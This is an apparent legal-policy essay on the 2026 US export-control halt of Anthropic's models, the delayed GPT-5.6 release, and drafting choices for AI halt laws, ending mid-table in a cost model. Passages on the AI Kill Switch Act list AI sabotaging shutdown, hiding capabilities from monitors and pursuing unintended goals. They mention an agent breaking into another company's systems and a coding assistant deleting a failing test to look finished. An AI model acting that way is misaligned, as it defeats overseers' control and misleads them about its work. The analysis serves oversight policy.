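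A court can still hear a claim that the department exceeded its powers, but the test is very demanding. In 2020 the department restricted exports to Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the act did not allow such a restriction on human rights grounds. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, explained that the company had to show a plain violation of a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute, and that an ordinary misreading of the law would not be enough. The D.C. Circuit compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass" and ruled against the company, partly because the act lets the department take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit.

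In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean, but that decision may not help much here because the Court based it on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act that the export act excludes. Anthropic could also have argued that the government denied it due process, but judges tend to defer to officials on national security. In the separate dispute over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the government's record and called it "slim", but a judge hearing a challenge to the June order might never have got as far as examining the record.

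The department's own appeal procedure is set out in BIS's *Part 756*. Anyone directly harmed by a decision can appeal within 45 days, and "is informed" letters are not on the rule's list of excluded decisions. Appeals go to the under secretary, so Anthropic would have been asking Kessler to overturn a letter from his own boss. The under secretary decides whether to hold a hearing and must rule within "a reasonable time". The order normally stays in force in the meantime.

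### The order step by step

The table compares the order with the nearest equivalent in the powers that regulators use against banks, mines, drug trials and traded companies.

| Step | The June 12 order | Comparable power |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would get the models | Mine closure: immediate danger to public health or safety |
| Evidence | Only a spoken account, according to Anthropic; the government's own evaluation, according to Kessler | FTC injunction: sworn statements shown to a judge |
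| Notice | First contact apparently on the day of the order | Clinical hold: officials usually try to settle the problem first |
| Written reasons | Legal grounds and the feared use, but no technical details | Clinical hold: reasons within 30 days |
| Hearing | None required before or after | Mine closure: government answers a request for relief within five days |
| Time limit | None; in force until a later letter | Trading suspension: ten business days |
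| Outside review | Very narrow | Temporary bank order: ten days to ask a district court for relief |
| Publication | Private letter; reporters obtained it | Trading suspension: public order |
| Conditions for lifting | None published | Clinical hold: answer within 30 days of a complete response |

The order had no time limit. The controls would continue until BIS revised or withdrew them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick could therefore keep both models offline without taking further action or presenting better evidence.

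How much notice Anthropic had is harder to judge. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government first contacted it that Friday. But the administration says Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, which would mean it had at least some warning from somebody. If officials had warned Anthropic days earlier and it had ignored them, the lack of a hearing would look less unfair.

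The department could have been more open without much delay. Mayer Brown suggests the department could have described the worrying abilities in technical terms and published a control in a temporary category that the export rules provide for new items. Every developer would then have known which abilities might bring its own model under the rule.

### Whether officials had to move so fast

Officials had a reasonable case for acting within hours. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept that ability from Fable 5's users, and the company expected that somebody would eventually defeat them across a wide range of tasks. An official reading Amazon's report on a Friday could not easily tell how broadly the new method worked. If foreign spies were already using it, every extra day would let them find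 more flaws, which they would still know about after a shutdown. Mayer Brown, which doubts the order's legal basis, accepts that publicly reported facts about the models supported the fear of foreign military use.

Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. It found in tests that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. The company argued that developers could hardly release anything new if the government recalled every model with a weakness of this kind. It accepted a halt power in principle but wanted it set out in a statute, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

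Anthropic had a stake in these results, but other laboratories could check them by running the same requests on the same models. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation, not on a phone call, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, carries out such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick sent the letter, along with an improved version, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

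Uncertainty could justify stopping Fable 5 for a weekend. It is a weaker reason for keeping the model offline until July, because comparing it with older models should have taken days at most. Officials may have had classified evidence of a larger danger, so nobody outside government can be certain the halt was a mistake. But a short conversation before the order would have revealed Anthropic's main argument, and a deadline afterwards would have forced somebody to answer it.

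### What the halt cost and how it ended

Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales in either of its statements. The halt covered a product that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials feared an attack on software, but organisations that used Mythos 5 to protect their own systems from such attacks lost it for at least two weeks.

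On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). This was the only lawsuit known to have challenged the order directly, and it ended without a ruling, so the department can rely on the same reading of the act in the future.

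Anthropic and the government settled the matter between themselves. The company trained a new filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. When announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic made four commitments:

- to give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them;
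- to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research; and
- to work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

It is unclear how far lifting the order depended on these measures. Anthropic described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. In withdrawing the controls, Lutnick referred to his bureau's evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). But in his June 26 letter he had noted both the company's progress on safeguards and its promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Early access for testers may be good policy, but the public cannot see what the company refused or conceded.

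*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. Cato opposes making developers get approval before a release, but thought this arrangement was worse in some ways than formal licensing, because a licensing agency would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. It also complained that standards were missing and claimed that no expert evaluation lay behind the order. Of these two criticisms, only the one about expert evaluation depends on Anthropic's account, which Kessler disputes.

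### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

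OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and thought it might have to stage the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. It said publicly that this should not become the normal way to release a model. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced a general release for July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

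The request did less damage than the order against Anthropic, because it came before release and caused only a short delay. Testers also had a working model and the developer's help. A drafter might reasonably prefer such a request to what happened on June 12, but nobody outside the talks could see what standard GPT-5.6 had to meet.

Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, but a White House official denied this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that release decisions belong entirely to the companies.

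### A voluntary framework that nobody could read

The White House official based this denial on an executive order that President Trump had signed on June 2. The order directed agencies to set up a framework for developers to volunteer new models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out any mandatory licence or advance approval. It also required the administration to create, by August, a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities and deciding which models the framework covers.

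The public could read the executive order but not the framework, which was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed list of hacking tests could help attackers, but that does not explain withholding the deadlines, the criteria for inclusion or a developer's right to object.

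The framework is formally voluntary, but the executive order did not change the Commerce Department's export powers, and Lutnick used them ten days after the president signed it. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

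A developer that hears this will probably lose a few weeks if it agrees to wait, but if it refuses, it may receive a letter with no end date, have to appeal to the same department, and have little chance in court. Most developers would agree to wait, even if they thought a letter would be unlawful. When they do, the official never has to send one or defend it before a judge. Weaker review of the formal power therefore lets an official get more by merely mentioning it.

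It is hard to prove that this is why OpenAI agreed. The company called its cooperation voluntary, and it was already working with officials before the Anthropic order. It may also have wanted the extra testing or the government's goodwill. But the same uncertainty would protect an official who had made a threat. Courts can sometimes examine whether an informal request was actually a threat. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the NRA to sue a New York regulator it accused of pressing insurers to drop the group because of its views. That case concerned free speech, and the NRA had been harmed because other companies complied, so it had more reason to sue than a developer that has agreed to a delay.

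Customers have even less to challenge in court. Legion could ask a judge to cancel a specific signed, dated letter, but a company waiting for GPT-5.6 in early July would have had to challenge OpenAI's own decision to delay the release.

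## Choices in drafting an AI halt law

Anyone writing a halt law has to decide what triggers an order, who gives it, whether the developer gets notice, and when the order starts and ends. They also have to decide what hearing follows, who carries the burden of proof, when a court can step in, what the public learns, and how to punish disobedience. Two bills in the US Congress cover nearly all of these choices and differ on many of them.

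### The texts and their status in December 2026

The most detailed text is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee to work on the bill in September and to add rules on containing models. Trahan published a revised outline on November 19, but no new bill text had followed by the end of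 the month.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on the same day in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into another company's systems. The bill is in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bills by early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

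Anthropic's own draft bill, which it had been circulating in Congress, leaked in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said a part that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

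The European Union already has a power of this kind. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. In the UK, a proposed amendment would let the government shut down data centres.

| Choice | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
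|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | Action is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| Notice | Required unless the risk is too imminent | None required | Normally at least ten working days, unless urgent |
| Effective date | On service | No delay specified | Not specified |
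| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | None | None |
| Hearing afterwards | Apply within 10 days; decision within 30 days of applying | Petition within 48 hours; no answer in five days means no | Prompt, if urgency prevented one before |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary at the hearing | Not specified | Commission must state its grounds |
| Court review | After a final order | Petition within 60 days of the order | EU courts |
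| Publication | Final orders, renewals and rescissions | None required, but developer tells users | Not specified |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day, through a court; prison if willful | $20 million a day, set by the department | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### A risk or an incident

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

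- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The mining law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Hodel* took this approach, naming the dangers that justified closing a mine. The approach also avoids the weakness of the new banking rule, because the harm doesn't have to be likely. A 5% chance of a $100 billion attack could qualify, while a wave of small frauds would not, even if it were certain, unless somebody could treat it as one incident. Drafters should settle how to count a campaign of attacks, since 200 break-ins at hospitals could do $2 billion of damage without any one coming near the threshold.

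The word "imminent" may limit officials less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk has to be close, but the harm could be far off. A half-trained model that might help somebody build a weapon in two years arguably presents a risk today. An official could use that reading to pause training early, when a pause harms customers least, but could also use it to skip procedures there was plenty of time to follow. A drafter could instead define "imminent" to mean that the harm might occur before an ordinary hearing could prevent it. The health secretary reasoned much this way when he suspended phenformin in 1977.

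*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the emergency power and the standard for auditors both apply only to catastrophic risks. With a threshold this high, officials who found a model doing serious but smaller harm would have to rely on other laws or on persuasion.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described Lieu's bill as a power over models that the government considers too dangerous. The text is narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of the following:

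- something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

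This trigger comes too late for some dangers. If a laboratory test suggested that a public model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the Secretary could not act on the test alone. The bill mentions "credible risk" only when describing the shutdown tools that developers might have to build. The trigger is very easy to meet for other dangers. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and a literal reading would allow an emergency order against it. The main protection would then be the requirement that any action be proportionate.

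The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast notes that the OpenAI break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use.

Lieu's bill could also fail to cover the newest models. It applies to a company that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, one released in June would have earned nothing the year before, and officials could not halt it until at least the following January. The Secretary could fix this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and then every year. Congress could more simply count revenue from all of a company's models.

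### Who gives the order, and who receives it

Each bill gives the decision to a single cabinet member. Under one, the Commerce Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. Under the other, the Homeland Security Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither bill requires a vote like the one the Federal Reserve's Board must take before emergency lending. The closest precedent is the health secretary's little-used personal power to suspend a drug.

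A single decision-maker can act fast, but can also act from spite or under pressure from the White House. The FRONTIER Act guards against such misuse mainly by requiring the Secretary to give the facts and reasons for a final order in writing. If the department has published methods for assessing the danger, its staff must also apply them to the model and attach the result. But the bill does not require the department to publish any methods, and the Secretary can issue a provisional order without the assessment.

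The FRONTIER Act would also give the Secretary a source of warnings from outside the department. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. These organisations would do some of the work that examiners do at a bank, though each developer would choose its own. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, so a judge asked to block a model might have less reason to trust their findings.

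The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while Lieu's bill allows 15 days. Drug companies have seven days to report an unexpected death. The 15-day deadline is a strange choice for a law whose emergency power depends on an incident having occurred, because the official who must determine this could learn of it after everyone else.

Nearly all these texts apply to developers, who may be unable to stop copies of a model once its weights are public. The UK amendment would apply to data centres instead, so it could stop a copy that the developer no longer controls, if that copy ran in a British data centre. But closing a data centre would also cut off all its other customers, including some that have nothing to do with AI. A law of this kind would need to let officials order the operator to disconnect a single customer before ordering the whole site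 to close.

### Notice and the first hours

Before issuing a provisional order, the Commerce Secretary would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The Secretary could skip these steps if the risk was too imminent to allow time for them, but would have to serve a written explanation with the order. The developer would then promptly get its chance to fix the problem. This follows the stricter approach in the 2026 cases over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, in which the California judge wanted a specific reason for haste.

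Officials could still use the exception for every order under section 8. Each order by definition concerns an imminent risk, so an official could repeat that finding as the reason for giving no notice. The official should have to explain why even a few hours' warning would be dangerous.

Lieu's bill requires no notice to the developer. EU law gives developers the most opportunity to be heard. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting a measure, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding and close the matter. A separate EU rule on product safety, which the AI Act applies to these developers, normally gives them at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly.

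An order under the FRONTIER Act would be "effective and enforceable" from the moment the Secretary serves it, so the bill rules out the ten-day wait for enforcement in *Parker*. The order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by renaming the system.

The Secretary could restrict only particular users, purposes or means of access, and each order must include a timetable for compliance, so the Secretary could stagger a shutdown. But section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to consider customers such as hospitals. Lieu's bill does more for customers. It would require the developer, as far as practicable, to tell users about the order and how it might affect them. When writing the rules on shutdown tools, the Secretary would also have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the option of moving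 users to a backup or an earlier version.

### The FRONTIER Act day by day

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of emergency order. A provisional order rests on a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and only after deciding any hearing the developer has requested.

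Suppose that the Secretary serves a provisional order without notice and that the developer applies for a hearing the next day. The latest dates would be:

- **Day 0:** The order takes effect.
- **Day 1:** The developer applies for a hearing, nine days before the deadline. It also asks the Secretary to rescind the order.
- **Day 3:** Four congressional committees receive the order, its preliminary basis and the reason for giving no notice.
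- **Day 15:** The Secretary must grant or refuse the request to rescind.
- **Day 31:** The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided it.
- **Day 38:** The provisional order ends, seven days after the decision, unless a final order has replaced it.
- **Day 128:** A final order issued on Day 38 ends unless the Secretary renews it.

A developer that applied on Day 10 might not get a decision until Day 40. The provisional order would then run for the full 45 days, because that limit applies whatever happens at the hearing. A final order issued on the last day would run to Day 135.

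A late decision would hurt the Secretary as well as the developer. If the Secretary did not decide the hearing by Day 45, the provisional order would end and no final order could replace it. A second provisional order against the same activity would need "materially different" facts. That requirement answers the complaint in *Sloan* about repeatedly renewing a short order.

Final orders are easier to prolong. The Secretary can renew one for 90 days at a time, any number of times. Each renewal needs a new finding on the current facts, but those facts could be unchanged. An old laboratory result that nobody had refuted might keep a model offline for a year. Unlike in the SEC's former practice, each renewal would come with published reasons that a court could review.

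Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. A request to lift the order must be answered within 14 days, about half the time the FDA has for a clinical hold.

### What the developer could win at the hearing

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the developer all the information behind it. The bill does not define "adequate evidence." Federal contracting rules, which use the phrase for suspending a contractor, define it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief. If judges adopted that meaning, the Secretary would need more than a suspicion but much less than proof. That standard is sensible for the first weeks of a halt but too low for a ban that officials can renew every 90 days.

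The FRONTIER Act's duty to disclose everything is unusually generous to the developer because it makes no exception for secrets. In *Hesai*, the Pentagon had to show the company only the unclassified evidence. Under the Act, a Secretary who learned of a danger from a spy might have to reveal the source to the developer or leave that evidence out. A drafter could instead require an unclassified summary and let lawyers with security clearances read the classified evidence.

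However, the Secretary would choose the hearing officer and make the decision. Bank agencies at least use an administrative law judge.

Lieu's bill gives the developer fewer protections. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request counts as refused. The bill assigns no burden of proof and doesn't require the Secretary to give the developer written reasons. It requires an explanation only to Congress, and sets no deadline for it.

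The one merit of treating silence as refusal is that the developer knows by the end of the first week that the Secretary will not help. But the rule rewards an official for ignoring a good argument, because a reply would have to address the developer's evidence and a court could find fault with it. The opposite rule, lifting the halt if nobody answers, would put dangerous models back online whenever an office was too busy to reply. The FRONTIER Act suggests a compromise, in which silence leaves the order in place for now but prevents officials from extending it.

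### When a court could step in

The most serious weakness of section 8 is that courts ordinarily may not review or suspend a provisional order until there is a final order, which only the Secretary can issue.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a halt of that length could easily end before any ordinary court review. If the developer applied for a hearing on Day 1, the Secretary could take until Day 31 to decide it and could not issue a final order before deciding. If the developer did not ask for a hearing, hoping to reach court sooner, the Secretary could issue a final order on Day 11 at the earliest. If the developer sued that same day, the court would have until Day 21 just to set a timetable, three days after the halt ended.

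The Secretary could also keep the model offline for as long as the provisional order allowed, up to 45 days, and then let the order lapse. Without a final order, the bar on review would never lift, and no judge would consider whether the danger was real. The developer would have less recourse than Sloan, whose case the Supreme Court could hear after the SEC's suspensions had ended. The rule against repeating a provisional order would also be hard to enforce, because a developer that received a second order on the same facts could not go straight to court to object.

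The bill lets courts hear claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. It less clearly covers a claim about a single order, such as that the Secretary halted a model to punish its developer's opinions. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue such claims because Congress had not clearly barred them. A court would probably hear the developer's claim, but the developer could spend the first weeks arguing over whether the bill allows it.

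The sponsors could reply that a halt over disputed laboratory tests needs a technical hearing more than it needs quick review by a judge, and that 31 days is a reasonable time to hold one. The Supreme Court's cases on delay give this argument some support where an independent body has already examined the evidence, as the grand jury had in *Mallen*. A referral from an outside verification organisation could serve a similar purpose. An order based only on the Secretary's own assessment of the evidence would be closer to *Barchi*, which the racing authorities lost.

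Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must handle the case as fast as it can. The burden then shifts to the developer. The judge may suspend the order only after finding it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so showing a strong chance of winning would apparently not be enough. Section 12(k) restricts stays of SEC orders in a similar way.

On this point Lieu's harsher-looking bill treats developers better. A developer can petition the D.C. Circuit on the day of the order and has 60 days to do so. The bill does not stop that court from suspending the halt while it considers the petition. The judges would have little to review, though, because the Secretary might have written nothing beyond the order, and appeals courts do not normally hear witnesses.

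Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove its case to a judge before a halt. That would prevent a repeat of what happened to the company in June, but it would also delay halts, as any court-first rule does. A company that might be the target of such orders has an obvious interest in that rule. A narrow check by a judge soon after the provisional order would be a middle option, so critics of Anthropic's rule do not have to accept the FRONTIER Act's bar on review.

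The EU's courts can also suspend a measure while a case is under way, although bringing a case does not suspend it automatically. Article 93 uses the word "request", which leaves some doubt about when a developer can bring a case. But a developer can be fined for ignoring a request, so it would have a good argument that the request is a decision it can challenge immediately.

### Closing off the other routes

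Section 8 also tries to stop officials from getting the same result under a looser law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the section as the exclusive way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause names the president and covers any action that has the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model on those grounds. Any such action taken outside the section is unenforceable. If a president ignored the clause, Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case would put the action in the category where presidential power is weakest, because Congress would have forbidden it.

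But whether the clause applies depends on the reason for the action. The June order rested on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. An official who cited that risk again without mentioning catastrophe could argue that the clause did not apply. The developer would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, probably without access to the government's internal messages.

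Congress could widen the clause to cover any order that stops general use of a model because of what the model can do. The clause would then need exceptions for ordinary export licences, government purchasing and court orders in private lawsuits. The wider clause would be harder to draft, but the present one does not cover the route officials have already used.

The words "any action" may also cover informal pressure. If an official called a developer and asked it to hold back a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the request would be an attempt to limit the model outside the section. The developer could sue at once, sooner than it could over a formal halt, because the bar on early review covers only provisional orders. But few developers would want to sue over a call, and making a request unenforceable changes nothing if the developer has already agreed to it. A duty to report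 such requests to Congress would be more effective.

### What the public would learn

The Commerce Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind an order, with redactions for trade secrets and security, but would not have to publish provisional orders. If the Secretary rescinded a provisional order early, the public would get the reasons for lifting it. If the order lapsed instead, the public might be told nothing, and no court would have reviewed it. The committees of Congress would know about it, because the Secretary must report every order to them within three days and its end within seven, but part of either report could be classified.

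The SEC publishes its trading suspensions on the first day, and Justice Brennan's complaint in *Sloan* shows why the notice should also give real reasons. Publishing the provisional order with the dangerous details removed would help users decide whether to wait or switch and let rival developers check their own models for the same fault. The case for delaying publication is stronger when a model has not been released, since no customer depends on it.

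Under Lieu's bill, the developer would tell users about the order, and it might prefer to describe the order as a technical problem. The Secretary should have to supply the wording or publish a separate notice.

### Penalties, and who may impose them

A fine for disobeying a halt order has to exceed what the developer earns by disobeying. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that violated an order could owe up to $10 million a day. If the halted model brought in $30 million a day, the company could pay the fine and keep two-thirds of the revenue. The bill addresses this with court orders and criminal penalties. If the government proves a violation, a judge must order the developer to comply. The bill explicitly states, as *Starbucks v. McKinney* now requires, that the government does not have to show irreparable harm. Anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten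 years.

Those punishments are hard to reconcile with the bar on early review. A court could apparently fine a developer, or imprison an executive, for disobeying a provisional order that the court was not allowed to examine. The Supreme Court upheld a similar scheme for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), but sellers there had been able to challenge the price rules promptly in a special court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court held that the government could not use a deportation order to prove a crime if the defendant had never had a fair chance to have a court review the order. A prosecutor who relied on an unreviewed halt would face the same objection. Congress could avoid it by letting the defendant challenge the order at trial.

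Lieu's bill doubles the maximum fine to $20 million a day but lets the Secretary of Homeland Security impose it after notice and a hearing inside the department. That procedure may conflict with *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before one of its own administrative judges and ordered him and his firm to pay $300,000. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that he had a right to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in the kinds of civil case that English common-law courts once heard, and it applied here because the SEC was seeking to punish something very close to ordinary fraud.

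A government lawyer defending Lieu's bill would rely on *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which *Jarkesy* did not overrule. *Atlas Roofing* allowed a federal agency to fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, because Congress had created new safety duties that did not exist in common law. A duty to keep an off switch for an AI system, or to obey an emergency order about one, would clearly be new as well.

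The developer would have a good reply based on *Jarkesy*. The Court gave most weight to the nature of the penalty, and it found the SEC's fines punitive partly because the statute based their size on factors such as blame and past violations. Lieu's bill similarly directs the Secretary to consider the developer's culpability, its previous violations and "any other factor that justice may require". If the fine followed a model's theft or fraud, the case might also resemble an ordinary negligence lawsuit. The government probably has the stronger case when a developer has defied an order, but at $20 million a day a developer would certainly raise the objection.

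Losing on this point would not invalidate the halt power, because *Jarkesy* concerns money penalties and not orders to switch off a model. Lieu's bill also lets the Attorney General sue for "appropriate relief". But a developer that expected its fine to be cancelled would be under less pressure to obey during the first days, when obedience matters most. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring the Attorney General to sue for the fine in federal court. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury would decide whether the developer had broken the order and the judge would set the amount. This takes longer than an agency fine, but it delays only the collection of the money, because the halt is already in force.

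## How long a halt should run before review

The FRONTIER Act would let a provisional order run for 45 days, while an SEC trading suspension ends after ten business days. A drafter choosing a limit can compare the cost of a halt with the harm it might prevent. The calculation needs three numbers: *p*, the chance that the model would cause serious harm if nobody halted it; *L*, the loss if that harm happened; and *c*, the cost of each day of the halt. The values of *p*, *L* and *c* below are illustrative, as are the reviews' error rates and the results calculated from them.

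### A halt with no review

Suppose a halt costs $30 million a day and lasts 45 days. It costs 45 × $30 million = $1.35 billion, whether or not the model was dangerous. Assume that it also prevents the whole loss, because the developer repairs the model in that time. Without the halt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, so the halt pays when:

*p* × *L* > 45 × *c*

If the loss would be $1 billion, a halt that costs $1.35 billion isn't worthwhile even when harm is certain. If the loss would be $50 billion, the halt is worthwhile once the probability of harm, *p*, exceeds 1.35 ÷ 50 = 2.7%.

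The FRONTIER Act sets its property-damage threshold at $1 billion, so a full-length order could cost more than the smallest disaster that would justify it. The U.S. House text has outside auditors judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. It does not require the Secretary to weigh the cost of a halt in the same way.

By the same calculation, the longest halt worth its cost is *p* × *L* ÷ *c* days. If the potential loss is $50 billion, a 0.5% chance of harm justifies a halt of about 8 days, and a 1% chance justifies about 17. A law could therefore allow a short halt on weak evidence but require stronger evidence to extend it.

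Judges have used similar reasoning for injunctions. In *American Hospital Supply* (1986), Judge Richard Posner compared the harm from wrongly refusing an injunction with the harm from wrongly granting one, each multiplied by the probability of that mistake. His formula ignores the harm a justified injunction does to the defendant. Ignoring the equivalent harm here would lower the break-even only from 2.7% to 2.6%. A dissenting judge objected to reducing the law of injunctions to a formula, and the inputs are at least as hard to measure for AI as for injunctions.

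### Adding a review on day 10

Suppose a reviewer examines every halt on day 10 and ends 80% of the mistaken ones. The other 20% run for the full 45 days. On average, a mistaken halt then lasts (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 45) = 17 days and costs $0.51 billion.

A warranted halt still costs $1.35 billion. If *p* is the probability that a halt is warranted, the expected cost in billions of dollars is 1.35*p* + 0.51(1 − *p*) for ordering a halt and 50*p* for not ordering one. The two are equal when *p* is 0.51 ÷ 49.16, or about 1%. An official can justify ordering a halt on weaker evidence if a prompt review will follow.

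Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose they wrongly lift 10% of warranted halts, and the harm then happens in full. Each of those cases costs $0.30 billion for the ten days plus the $50 billion loss. The average cost of a warranted halt rises to (0.9 × 1.35) + (0.1 × 50.30) = $6.245 billion, and the expected cost of halting becomes:

6.245*p* + 0.51(1 − *p*) = 0.51 + 5.735*p*

A halt with no review costs $1.35 billion. With the review, the expected cost in billions of dollars is 0.51 + 5.735*p*, which is lower if *p* is below about 15% and higher if *p* is above that.

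| Expected cost in $ billions (illustrative) | *p* = 1% | *p* = 3% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
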